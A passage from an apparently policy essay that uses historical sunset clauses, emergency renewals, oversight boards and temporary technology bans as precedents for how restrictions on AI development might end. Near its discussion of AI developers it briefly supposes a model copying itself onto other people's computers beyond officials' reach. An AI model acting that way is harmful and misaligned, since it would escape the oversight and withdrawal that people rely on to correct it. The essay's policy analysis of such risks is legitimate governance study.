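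The lapse has still changed the bargaining. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Supporters of the programme want to renew it before the new Congress, perhaps by adding it to the annual defence bill. Members could then vote against section 702 only by voting against the whole bill, and would lose most of the leverage the expiry date gave them. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, treats the matter as unsettled.

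An AI law could have the same problem. If Congress let a power to halt training expire but existing orders remained valid, a company could stay under an order with no end date.

### Presidents who renew their own emergencies

An annual deadline is a much weaker limit when the person who holds the power can renew it. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when four old emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933. Under the Act, every emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. About fifty emergencies were in force at the end of 2025. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every later president has renewed the emergency.

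Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case that was not about emergencies, that Congress could not use such votes to override the executive. Since 1985 Congress has had to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency over the border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress fell short of the two-thirds majorities it needed to override him.

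The number of emergencies overstates the problem somewhat, because many support sanctions against foreign governments or criminals that Congress might well vote to keep. But the burden of ending an emergency still falls on its opponents, just as it would if the law had no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act would likewise let the Secretary of Commerce renew his or her own orders.

### When another law can do the same job

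A power can also survive its expiry date if the government finds a second law that allows the same thing. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which let the US government restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, expired in 1990, in 1994 and for the last time in August 2001. Each time the president declared an emergency under a different statute and kept the export rules in force. Part of the stated threat was that the Act had expired, which left foreigners with unrestricted access to American goods. The controls depended on the emergency declared in 2001 for 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. (In 2026 the government turned export controls on AI models.)

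Few members of Congress wanted the controls to disappear. Congress had failed to agree on a new statute, and the emergency kept the controls in force without one. But a president could use the same method to keep a control that Congress had deliberately allowed to lapse.

In 2020, Michigan had a 1976 law that ended an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it, and a 1945 law that set no time limit. When legislators refused to extend the Covid emergency beyond April, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on the 1945 law until the state's Supreme Court struck that law down in October. Within days, the health department used a third law, on epidemics, to reimpose many of the same restrictions. The legislature repealed the 1945 law in 2021, through a citizens' petition that the governor could not veto, but the epidemic law remained in force.

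South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve any extension of a state of emergency. In March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month, and it lasted just over two years.

### Changing who renews

Pennsylvania is the clearest comparison because its rule changed during an emergency. Governor Tom Wolf declared a disaster over opioid addiction in January 2018. The old rule let him renew it every 90 days, and he did so for more than three years. In May 2021 voters approved a constitutional amendment that limits a declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. That August, legislative leaders declined to extend the opioid declaration, and it ended. Voters had also let the legislature end an emergency without the governor's signature, and it ended the Covid emergency this way in June.

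The drug problem had not been solved by August 2021, but renewal now needed the legislature's agreement. Republicans ran the legislature and opposed Wolf, a Democrat. A legislature friendly to him might have kept agreeing to renewals.

Texas has put expiry dates on whole agencies since 1977. Most come up for review every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. By the early 2020s the legislature had abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 others or moved their work elsewhere. Most reviews left the agency in place, often with new rules. Gersen writes that about half of the American states passed similar laws after 1976, but that enthusiasm soon faded because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little.

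The Texas deadlines also give politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would have extended several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on other matters. In 2019 the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, though most members apparently did not want to abolish it. Governor Greg Abbott saved the board with emergency powers he held because of Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

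### Rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger kind of expiry date in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. Then a simple majority of the legislature could extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. At the 80% threshold, if all 435 members of the US House voted, 88 could end an emergency by voting against an extension.

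Ackerman's rising vote thresholds for renewal would have little effect at first, while most people are frightened, but would become much harder to meet as they calm down. The House passed the PATRIOT Act in October 2001 by 357 votes to 66, or 84%. In December 2005 it approved the main renewal by 251 to 174, or 59%, too few to pass even Ackerman's 60% stage. In Britain, Labour held about a third of the seats after the 1983 election, enough to block a renewal that needed 70%.

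South Africa's constitution has a mild version of Ackerman's rule. It requires a simple majority to extend an emergency the first time and 60% for later extensions. The government avoided the rule during the pandemic by not declaring an emergency, so the case is better evidence about substitute laws than about rising majorities. A government could also avoid the rule by passing the emergency powers as ordinary legislation, which needs only a simple majority. It would have more reason to do so as the required majority rose, so Ackerman's rule might speed up the conversion of emergency powers into ordinary law.

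A pause on AI development could also end too early. A company that wanted it to end would have to persuade only a fifth of one chamber, so a small, well-funded minority could end the pause while it was still needed.

### Which features go with an ending

| Power | Who had to act to keep it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British terrorism powers | A parliament the government usually controlled | Renewed for 25 years, then mostly made permanent |
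| Section 215 | Congress and the president | Narrowed in 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Congress and the president | Three long renewals, then a lapse in 2026 with collection continuing |
| US national emergencies | The president alone | About fifty in force |
| Pennsylvania's opioid emergency, old rule | The governor alone | Renewed for more than three years |
| Pennsylvania's opioid emergency, new rule | A legislature run by the governor's opponents | Ended when the legislature declined to extend it |

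In these cases, powers ended most easily when someone other than their holder had to renew them and had a political reason to refuse. Having an acceptable alternative to fall back on probably made it easier to let section 215 end. The length of the term seems to matter less, since Britain's powers survived annual votes and American emergencies are still extended by annual notices.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. It comes from a handful of well-known cases, half of them about terrorism, and legislatures tend to put expiry dates on powers that were already controversial. Gersen knew of no comprehensive study of how often temporary laws are renewed, and concluded from scattered examples that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was normal. Pennsylvania is the best evidence, because the rule changed while the governor and the emergency stayed the same, but it is only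 one state.

An expiry date might well be more likely to end a pause on AI training than it has been to end surveillance powers, because AI companies would lobby against every renewal, while most people under surveillance don't know they are being watched. The outcome would also depend on what other controls existed. If there were none, a legislator who still feared the technology would have to choose between renewing the full pause and leaving the companies unrestrained. A permanent law requiring tests and incident reports would make it easier to let the pause lapse, though that law would itself be a lasting restriction.

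## Appointed authorities that rule until conditions are met

An overseer's authority can also end when certain conditions are met, rather than on a set date. Unelected bodies have controlled elected governments and private companies on roughly these terms, sometimes for decades. They are the closest precedents for AI restrictions that would end this way. Financial control boards in New York City and Washington gave up their main powers, but a similar board in Puerto Rico, the High Representative in Bosnia and the US government's conservatorship of two mortgage companies still had theirs in December 2026.

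### Two boards that gave up control

New York City had borrowed for years to pay its running costs, and in the spring of 1975 the banks stopped lending to it. That September the state created a control board of the governor, the mayor, the state and city comptrollers (elected financial officers) and three private citizens chosen by the governor. The board could reject the city's budget plans, borrowing and union contracts.

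Under rules from 1978, the board's main powers would end once the city had balanced its budget for three years in a row, could borrow what it needed from ordinary investors, and had paid off the debts that the federal government had guaranteed. The two comptrollers certified the borrowing condition, and the board decided whether the city had met all three. The city balanced its budget from 1981, and the board suspended its main powers in 1986. It could have taken control again if the city had missed a debt payment or run a deficit of more than $100 million. Neither happened, and the board closed in 2008 when its law expired. By then the city's voters had put several of the board's rules, including the balanced budget, into the city charter.

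Washington, D.C., faced a deficit of about $722 million in 1995 and could hardly borrow. Congress created a five-member board, appointed by President Clinton, that could overrule the mayor and council on budgets, borrowing and contracts. The board took over the schools in 1996. In 1997 Congress also put it in charge of nine city departments, which left Mayor Marion Barry with little to run.

The board would suspend its work once it certified that the city had balanced its budget for four consecutive years and had adequate access to credit at reasonable interest rates. The city balanced its budgets from 1997 to 2000, and the board stopped work in September 2001. The city had a lot of help from a booming economy and from Congress, which in 1997 took over the cost of the city's prisons and courts and about $5 billion in pension obligations. As in New York, the controls could return, for example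 if the city defaulted on its debts.

Washington's board failed Rossiter's test because it held the power and also judged when to give it up, but it still left on time. Auditors had published the budget figures, so the board would have struggled to justify staying.

### Puerto Rico, ten years on

In 2015 Puerto Rico's government announced that it could not pay debts of more than $70 billion, as AP's *Federal board offers $3B settlement to restructure Puerto Rico power company debt* recounts. The American bankruptcy code did not cover the territory's government, so in 2016 Congress passed PROMESA, a law that provided a way to restructure the debt and created an oversight board. The president appoints the board's members. US citizens who live in Puerto Rico can't vote for president or elect a voting member of Congress, so they have no say in who chooses the board.

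The board approves fiscal plans, budgets and large contracts, and also rules on quite small payments. In December 2025 it refused to let the Government Ethics Office pay its staff an extra $400 each, according to The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Public Workers Get US$600 Bonus* (2026). El Nuevo Día's *OGP remite a la Junta Fiscal recomendación de pago de $66 millones* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the governor was waiting for the board to review $66 million in back pay that the government had owed teachers since 2018.

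Congress copied the exit test almost unchanged from Washington's. In the official text from the Government Publishing Office, the board terminates "upon certification by the Oversight Board" that the government has adequate access to credit at reasonable interest rates and has met a budget test for at least four consecutive years. According to LegalFix's copy of the statute, *§ 2149. Termination of Oversight Board*, the government must prepare its budget and keep its spending within its revenue in each of those years under "modified accrual" accounting. Under this standard, a bill generally counts when the government incurs it, so a government can't balance its budget by paying late.

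The accounting standard probably explains why two officials disagree about whether the budgets balanced before 2025–26. The board's director, Robert Mujica, says the budgets have balanced ever since the board began certifying them, according to El Diario NY's *Las alertas del director de la Junta en Puerto Rico* (2026). In a speech published in El Nuevo Día's *Lee el segundo Mensaje de Situación de Estado de Jenniffer González* (2026), Governor Jenniffer González claims that her budget for 2025–26 was the first balanced one the board had certified. Primera Hora's *Jenniffer González destaca logros en las finanzas del gobierno* (2026) reports that the budgets for 2025–26 and 2026–27 were the first consecutive pair that the board and the government had developed together and that met the standard.

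In El Nuevo Día's *Junta de Supervisión avala el nuevo presupuesto* (2026), the speaker of the island's House of Representatives therefore counts two budgets completed and two remaining. On his count, the fourth year would end on 30 June 2029, thirteen years after PROMESA became law. That date may be optimistic, because the test covers actual spending as well as budgets, the audited accounts are far behind schedule, and the board is still checking whether the first two budgets complied.

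The other half of the test, adequate access to credit, depends on investors. According to the Financial Oversight and Management Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, this access will be possible only once Puerto Rico has restructured all its debt. The board has completed 12 restructurings, but more than $10 billion of the state power company's debt remains. In June 2026 the board offered $3 billion to the bondholders who had not settled. A group of them rejected the offer in July, according to The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Board Cites US$32M Fuel Cost* (2026). If the board strictly requires all debt to be restructured, this dispute over electricity bonds is enough to keep the whole government's budget under supervision.

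*PROMESA Has Failed* (2021), a report by the campaign group Center for Popular Democracy, argued that the board's spending cuts and generous payments to bondholders were holding back the economy and would probably make the debt unsustainable again. If so, the board was making the conditions for its own exit harder to meet. The board claims to have saved Puerto Rico more than $76 billion, or $38 for every dollar it spent, but the Rio Times found no independent audit of these figures. The board's figures imply that it has spent about $2 billion, which comes out of Puerto Rico's own budget and includes pay for staff, lawyers and consultants, though the board's members are unpaid.

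### Bosnia, where conditions replaced a date

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war in Bosnia that had killed about 100,000 people. It divided the country into two largely self-governing "entities", one of them the Serb-run Republika Srpska, and created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. Two years later the Peace Implementation Council, the group of countries and organisations behind the agreement, endorsed the High Representative's power to impose laws and dismiss elected officials. In 2004 one High Representative dismissed almost 60 people in a single day.

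The council's Steering Board began preparing to close the office in 2006. In February 2007 it decided against confirming the closure and aimed for 30 June 2008 instead, as the OHR's *Maintaining Progress* (2007) records (OHR stands for the Office of the High Representative). A year later it dropped the date and adopted conditions. The declaration by the Peace Implementation Council (2008) set five objectives and two further conditions, which became known as "5+2":

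- an acceptable and sustainable division of public property between the state and lower levels of government
- an acceptable and sustainable settlement of defence property
- completion of an arbitration award on the disputed district of Brčko
- fiscal sustainability, including a permanent method for sharing out tax revenue
- an entrenched rule of law, which meant adopting certain laws and strategies
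- a signed association agreement with the European Union
- a positive assessment of the situation by the Steering Board, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement.

Outsiders can easily check whether Bosnia has signed an agreement or adopted a strategy. But the Steering Board decides what counts as "acceptable and sustainable", and the last condition depends only on the Board's opinion. Bosnia could meet the other six conditions and the office could still stay open.

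Bosnia signed the European agreement in June 2008, and the international supervision of Brčko was suspended in 2012. There has been little progress on the list since then, which the OHR's own summary blames on "chronic disagreement among the main political parties". In an October 2026 report, the High Representative found no progress on the list, according to *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*, a Bulgarian news report by 24 Chasa.

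Public property is the clearest example of the deadlock. The office insists that only a state-level law can settle the issue. Republika Srpska's leaders want the entity to own the property, but they also want the office to close, and they would have to give up one aim to achieve the other. Parties that see the office as protection against secession have little reason to offer them a compromise that would lead to its closure.

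The main foreign powers all say they want the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia closed. The American envoy Tammy Bruce told the UN Security Council in May 2026 that the office "was never intended to be a permanent institution" (European Western Balkans, *Schmidt warns of Bosnia's "silent deconstruction"*, 2026). In October, she added that a successful High Representative works to make the job unnecessary (Dnevnik.ba, *Američka predstavnica u UN-u*, 2026). The EU's foreign policy chief also wants the office to close (Dnevnik.ba, *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a*, 2026), while Russia and China would abolish it at once.

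The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, stepped down on 1 July, under pressure from the Trump administration according to 24 Chasa. Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reports that the Steering Board gave itself until 14 July to choose a successor but failed because the Americans and Europeans rejected each other's candidates. The American diplomat Louis Crishock was still acting High Representative after the board met again in December. He said he would carry out the full mandate until the members agreed on somebody (N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*). Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that Christopher Geidt, a British lord, has proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. The Steering Board abandoned that kind of deadline in 2008.

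### Two mortgage companies

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, guarantee them and sell them to investors. They support about 70% of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). In September 2008, as the housing market collapsed, their regulator put both into conservatorship, which gave the regulator the powers of their shareholders, directors and managers.

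The law set no measurable test for ending the conservatorship. The regulator said at the time that its director would end it after deciding the companies were safe and solvent again. The Treasury put in about $190 billion to keep them afloat. They returned to profit in 2012, but from then on the Treasury took nearly all their profits, so they could not build up the capital they would need to stand alone. The Treasury has received about $300 billion from them. The government began letting them keep their earnings in 2019, and a 2021 agreement finally included a number among the conditions for release, requiring capital worth 3% of their assets. In January 2025 the Treasury recovered its right to veto a release.

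President Trump tried to end government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in his first term and failed. In 2025 his officials planned to sell 5% to 15% of the companies' stock, at a valuation of about $500 billion. By February 2026 the regulator's director, Bill Pulte, said "we don't have to do that", according to Murray (2026), in *Federal Housing Chief Signals Administration May Skip Fannie, Freddie IPOs*. The administration had found other uses for the companies, such as having them buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to make housing more affordable. Pulte had also made himself chairman of both. Federal law bars the director from holding a position at either company, but his agency maintains that he has the authority.

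In June Trump gave Pulte a second job as acting director of national intelligence, the appointment that helped cause section 702 to lapse. Susan Wachter, a real estate professor, said that efforts to release Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac appeared to have stalled, and she doubted that anyone in 2008 had expected the conservatorship to last 18 years (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). The push for privatization had fallen apart by November, according to Pascus (2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*).

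### Why two gave up control and three did not

| Case | Exit test | Who certifies | Could the restricted party pass alone? | Overseer's gain from staying | Fear of its departure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Three balanced budgets, credit, guaranteed debts repaid | The board, with two comptrollers | Mostly | Small | Low, as controls could return | Main powers suspended after 11 years |
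| Washington | Four balanced budgets, credit | The board | With federal money | Small | Low, as controls could return | Suspended after 6 years |
| Puerto Rico | Nearly the same as Washington's | The board | No, creditors must settle | Fees for staff and advisers | Moderate, a new bankruptcy | In force after 10 years |
| Bosnia | Five objectives, two conditions | The Steering Board | No, rival parties must agree | Foreign influence | High, secession or war | In force after 31 years |
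| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | None in the law | The regulator, with the Treasury's consent | No | Profits and control of housing policy | High, dearer mortgages | In force after 18 years |

Both boards that gave up control had numerical tests, but Puerto Rico's board has one too and remains in control. Washington and Puerto Rico are the best comparison, because Congress wrote nearly the same test for both and let both boards certify the result. With a numerical test, Washington's board could not find excuses to stay. The test was not enough to end the board's control in Puerto Rico, where the government lacked acceptable accounts and creditors would not settle.

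A better way to separate the cases is by whether the supervised body can pass the test without other people's agreement. New York and Washington could cut spending, raise taxes and wait for investors to notice. Bosnia's government can't pass a property law if the parties in parliament block it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not build up capital while the Treasury was taking their profits, however well they ran their businesses.

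The overseer's own gains explain less of why these authorities last. Only with the mortgage companies did the government earn very large sums by staying in control, and even there Congress and several administrations held back from ending that control mainly because they disagreed about what should replace it and worried about the housing market. The High Representative's office employs people who would lose their jobs if it closed, but nobody seems to think it survives for that reason.

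Fear of what would happen after the authority leaves probably matters more. Without a government guarantee, investors in mortgage bonds would want higher returns, and home buyers would probably pay for them. In Bosnia, the fear is secession or renewed fighting. Creditors of New York and Washington had less to fear, because a missed payment would have brought the controls back. PROMESA's termination section has no such trigger.

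Five cases can't show which of these mechanisms matters most, especially since the three that lasted combine several of them. Those three also had harder problems to solve, because a city can balance its budget in a few good years but few countries have settled an ethnic conflict that quickly.

### The conditions were not met

People who defend an overseer's long stay usually answer that the overseer promised to leave once the conditions were met, and they haven't been met yet. When Schmidt announced his departure, his office said he had hoped to leave with the 5+2 list complete, but that the office's work remained essential because Bosnia had not carried out key reforms (Karadza (2026), in *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*).

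This is a good defence if the conditions measure the danger and the overseer isn't helping to keep them unmet. It is weak for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became profitable within four years but stayed short of capital because of the government's own claim on their profits. The justification also changed, from rescuing two failing companies to protecting the mortgage market from the effects of releasing them.

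Puerto Rico's case is less clear. It is reasonable to demand better accounting from a government that lost track of its debts, and the government was largely responsible for improving it. But the board negotiates with the power company's bondholders on the island's behalf, so it shares responsibility for the lack of a settlement. The board's critics would add that its fiscal plans slowed the recovery.

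The danger looks real in Bosnia. The October report described a growing tendency towards the de facto separation of Republika Srpska. But the list is a poor measure of that danger, since the parties could settle the ownership of barracks and still threaten secession. Critics have long argued that the office also lets politicians avoid compromise, because a foreigner can impose the unpopular decision and take the blame. Three decades of deadlock are consistent with that argument, but also with the view that only the office has held the country together. Testing which is right would require closing the office, which its defenders consider too dangerous.

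### What carries over to AI developers

Puerto Rico's accounting problem would probably be worse for AI, because the island had a recognised standard to adopt, while nobody has yet defined the monitoring milestone that OpenAI wants developers to reach. If a restriction on AI ends after several years of satisfactory results, those years can't begin until the overseer and the companies agree on how to measure the results. A legislature could reduce the delay by defining the measure before the restriction starts and having outside auditors publish the results.

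The designer of a restriction should also ask who could prevent it from ending. A company can fix its own model and submit it for testing, but it can't produce a scientific consensus or make China sign a treaty. A restriction that depends on either could last as long as Bosnia's appointed authority. Washington's example suggests that a society that wants a restriction to end may have to fund part of the work needed to meet its conditions, such as alignment research that no single company has enough reason to fund.

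A government that profits from AI companies while restricting them would be in the Treasury's position. The United States would be in that position under MacAskill's proposed international project. Dependence could also grow as it did in the mortgage market. If customers and insurers came to treat government approval as proof that a model was safe, they would resist any plan to stop issuing approvals.

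The credit market has no good equivalent in AI. Investors lose their own money if they lend to a city that can't repay, so their willingness to lend is useful evidence from people outside the board. An insurer that agreed to cover the damage a model might do would give similar evidence, but no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and its premium would not reflect them.

The power to bring controls back would work for AI only in some cases. New York's deficits would have shown up in its accounts, and the board could have stepped in before they did much lasting harm. Officials could almost as easily withdraw a chatbot that had started giving dangerous advice. But they could not count on withdrawing a model that had copied itself to other people's computers, so people would be less reassured about lifting controls by knowing they could be reimposed.

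The pressure on the authority to leave would also come from different people. A control board overrules voters, who can complain that they have lost their right to govern themselves. New York's elected mayor had a seat on its board. An AI regulator would overrule shareholders and managers, who have more money for lobbying but a weaker democratic complaint. If the company got its freedom back too soon, people outside it would bear most of the harm.

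## Temporary bans and monopolies on risky technologies

Control boards and conservators supervise a government or a company. Many AI proposals would instead forbid an activity, such as training a model above a certain size, until people understand it better. Scientists and governments have tried this in several other fields. They relaxed the rules on gene splicing within a few years. But the ban on commercial whaling has lasted 40 years and California's ban on new nuclear plants has lasted 50, though both were adopted as provisional.

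### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could splice a gene from one organism into a bacterium, which would then copy it. They called the result recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

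The pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that nearly all the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few would still have to wait. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change as methods and estimates of the risk improved.

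In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned these principles into guidelines. Some scientists, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, warned against regulation by NIH, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working hours over the next two years.

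Because the work continued, biologists could test whether it was dangerous. Most used a strain of bacteria, E. coli K-12, that had lived in laboratories for so long that it could hardly survive in the human gut, let alone cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also ran one of the feared experiments. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 in a maximum-security laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

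The rules changed more slowly than scientific opinion. The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for revising them, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. Some members of Congress also wanted a new regulatory agency. NIH did not finish its revision until December 1978.

The new version did contain a revision procedure, and NIH then amended the guidelines every few months. An amendment in January 1980 eased the requirements for many experiments with K-12. About 80% of all studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), so evidence about one strain was enough to ease the rules for much of the field. By the early 1980s most experiments faced only light requirements. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

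The strict early controls were temporary, but the NIH guidelines themselves never ended. In August 2026, nearly 50 years after introducing them, NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes, but would remove some requirements for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was much stricter. Only the US government could own plutonium, enriched uranium or any sizeable reactor, and a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran everything from bombs to basic research. Congress wanted to keep the bomb secret. It also said in the Act that it could not yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, so the law would need revising.

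The Act had two rules for ending its restrictions. Once the Commission considered a civilian use practical, it had to report this to the president, who would pass the report to Congress. The Commission could license the use only after Congress had had 90 days to consider the report. Under the second rule, Americans could not share information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against atomic weapons existed.

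Research continued throughout, in government laboratories and at contractors such as General Electric and Westinghouse. In 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho powered four light bulbs, and by 1953 a prototype submarine reactor was running. The case for secrecy weakened because the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952. Both countries were also building power reactors, and American politicians did not want to fall behind.

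In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which let private companies own reactors under licence and let the government share civil technology with friendly countries. This ended the monopoly on civil nuclear power, even though Congress had never declared that international safeguards were in place, which was one of the original conditions for ending it. Congress replaced that condition with separate agreements between the United States and each partner country.

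Companies still hesitated to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress limited their liability for what was meant to be ten years, and has since extended that limit to 2065. The government also kept ownership of reactor fuel until 1964, and it has never given up its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

The nuclear case is an awkward precedent for the AI monopoly MacAskill describes. Congress was able to open civil nuclear power to companies and keep the government monopoly on weapons because a power station and a bomb are different objects, even though they share some materials. With advanced AI, the model a company wants to sell may be the same one a government wants to keep as a weapon.

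### Two pauses on pathogen research

"Gain-of-function" research gives a virus or another microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters think it helps them recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an enhanced virus could leak and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after several safety incidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS (NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*).

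The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* explains that the pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. Officials expected to finish the policy in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), but took until December 2017. During the pause, consultants estimated the risks and benefits on paper, and an advisory board concluded that only a small subset of the experiments needed extra oversight. NIH exempted about half of the 21 projects it had stopped.

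The US pause on funding gain-of-function research ended when the health department issued a framework for deciding which projects to fund, although nobody had shown that the research was safe (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts generally welcomed the framework, but that some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish dangerous findings responsibly.

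In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension, one day before a stricter review policy from 2024 was due to take effect. In it, he blamed the previous administration for weak oversight and cited COVID-19 as a warning. The suspension was to last "at least until" the government completed a replacement policy, which the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required within 120 days.

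The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It continues the suspension until the agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the new review system. It gives them 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The earlier date seems to have passed without any guidance.

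Some of the research will stay banned after that, because the policy permanently bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe more transmissible or helping it evade immunity, if they could seriously harm society. A project that might fall into one of these categories can go ahead if an independent review body finds that it does not. For the banned experiments, a temporary suspension has become a lasting rule, although officials must review the policy at least every four years.

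It is unclear which research the ban covers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (Huxiu, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd main target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics.

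Both pauses were to end when the government completed a document, which it could do quickly or put off indefinitely. Completing the document is almost no evidence of how great the danger is, which may be why lifting the pause in 2017 did not settle the argument.

### The whaling moratorium

Industrial whaling had driven several species close to extinction by the 1970s, and scientists could not reliably estimate how many whales remained. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose member countries set catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to set every commercial limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised a full assessment by 1990 and said it would then consider limits above zero, but it did not promise to adopt any.

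The scientists designed a method for setting catch limits using only the record of past catches and regular surveys of living whales. The limit is lower when the surveys are less certain, and it is zero if a population seems to be below 54% of its original size. They tested the method on computer simulations of a century of whaling, including cases in which the surveys were biased or whalers had lied about their catches. The Commission accepted the method in 1994.

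But the ban stayed, at first because governments that opposed whaling wanted a system of inspection. They had good reason, because it had recently emerged that Soviet fleets had secretly killed well over 100,000 whales. Negotiations over inspection broke down in 2006. By then, many governments objected to killing whales at all, however many there were, and better population estimates couldn't resolve that objection. The British government, for example, now calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" (Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*).

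The voting rule also protects the ban, because setting a new catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes. If 60 countries vote, 16 can block it. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have made commercial whaling possible again, but it was withdrawn on the last day of the Commission's meeting (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

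Countries that wanted to hunt whales got around the moratorium instead of lifting it. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to do the same. Iceland may now ban whaling permanently. Its government plans to propose the ban in February 2027 and has the majority to pass it, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

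### Nuclear plants and their waste

In June 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Legislators passed the law days before a referendum on a much stricter measure, which voters rejected. The official reason was economic, since a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early at its customers' expense. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted the economic purpose.

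In 1982 Congress committed the federal government to start taking nuclear waste by 1998. It later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate. Nevada fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it. Engineers learned a good deal in the meantime, and Finland has built a deep repository for its own waste. But California's condition requires federal approval, and California's power companies cannot make Nevada accept a repository.

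Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983 and repealed it in 2016, when the United States was no closer to a permanent repository. Supporters of the repeal argued that nuclear power could cut carbon emissions and that plants could safely store their waste on site for decades. Montana repealed its restrictions in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Legislators in all three states decided that the condition was no longer worth waiting for.

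### Why some ended and others did not

| Restriction | Could research continue? | Who could lift it? | Who could meet the condition? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Yes, with containment | NIH, advised largely by scientists | Biologists, through experiments | Mostly relaxed within six years |
| Atomic monopoly | Yes, under government control | Congress | Government laboratories, and other countries for the safeguards | Civil power opened after eight years |
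| Pathogen pause of 2014 | Only in part | The executive branch | The executive branch | Lifted after three years |
| Pathogen suspension of 2025 | Only in part | The executive branch | The executive branch | Still in force, with a lasting ban on some work |
| Whaling moratorium | Yes | Three-quarters of the countries voting | Scientists for the catch method, governments for inspection | Still in force after 40 years |
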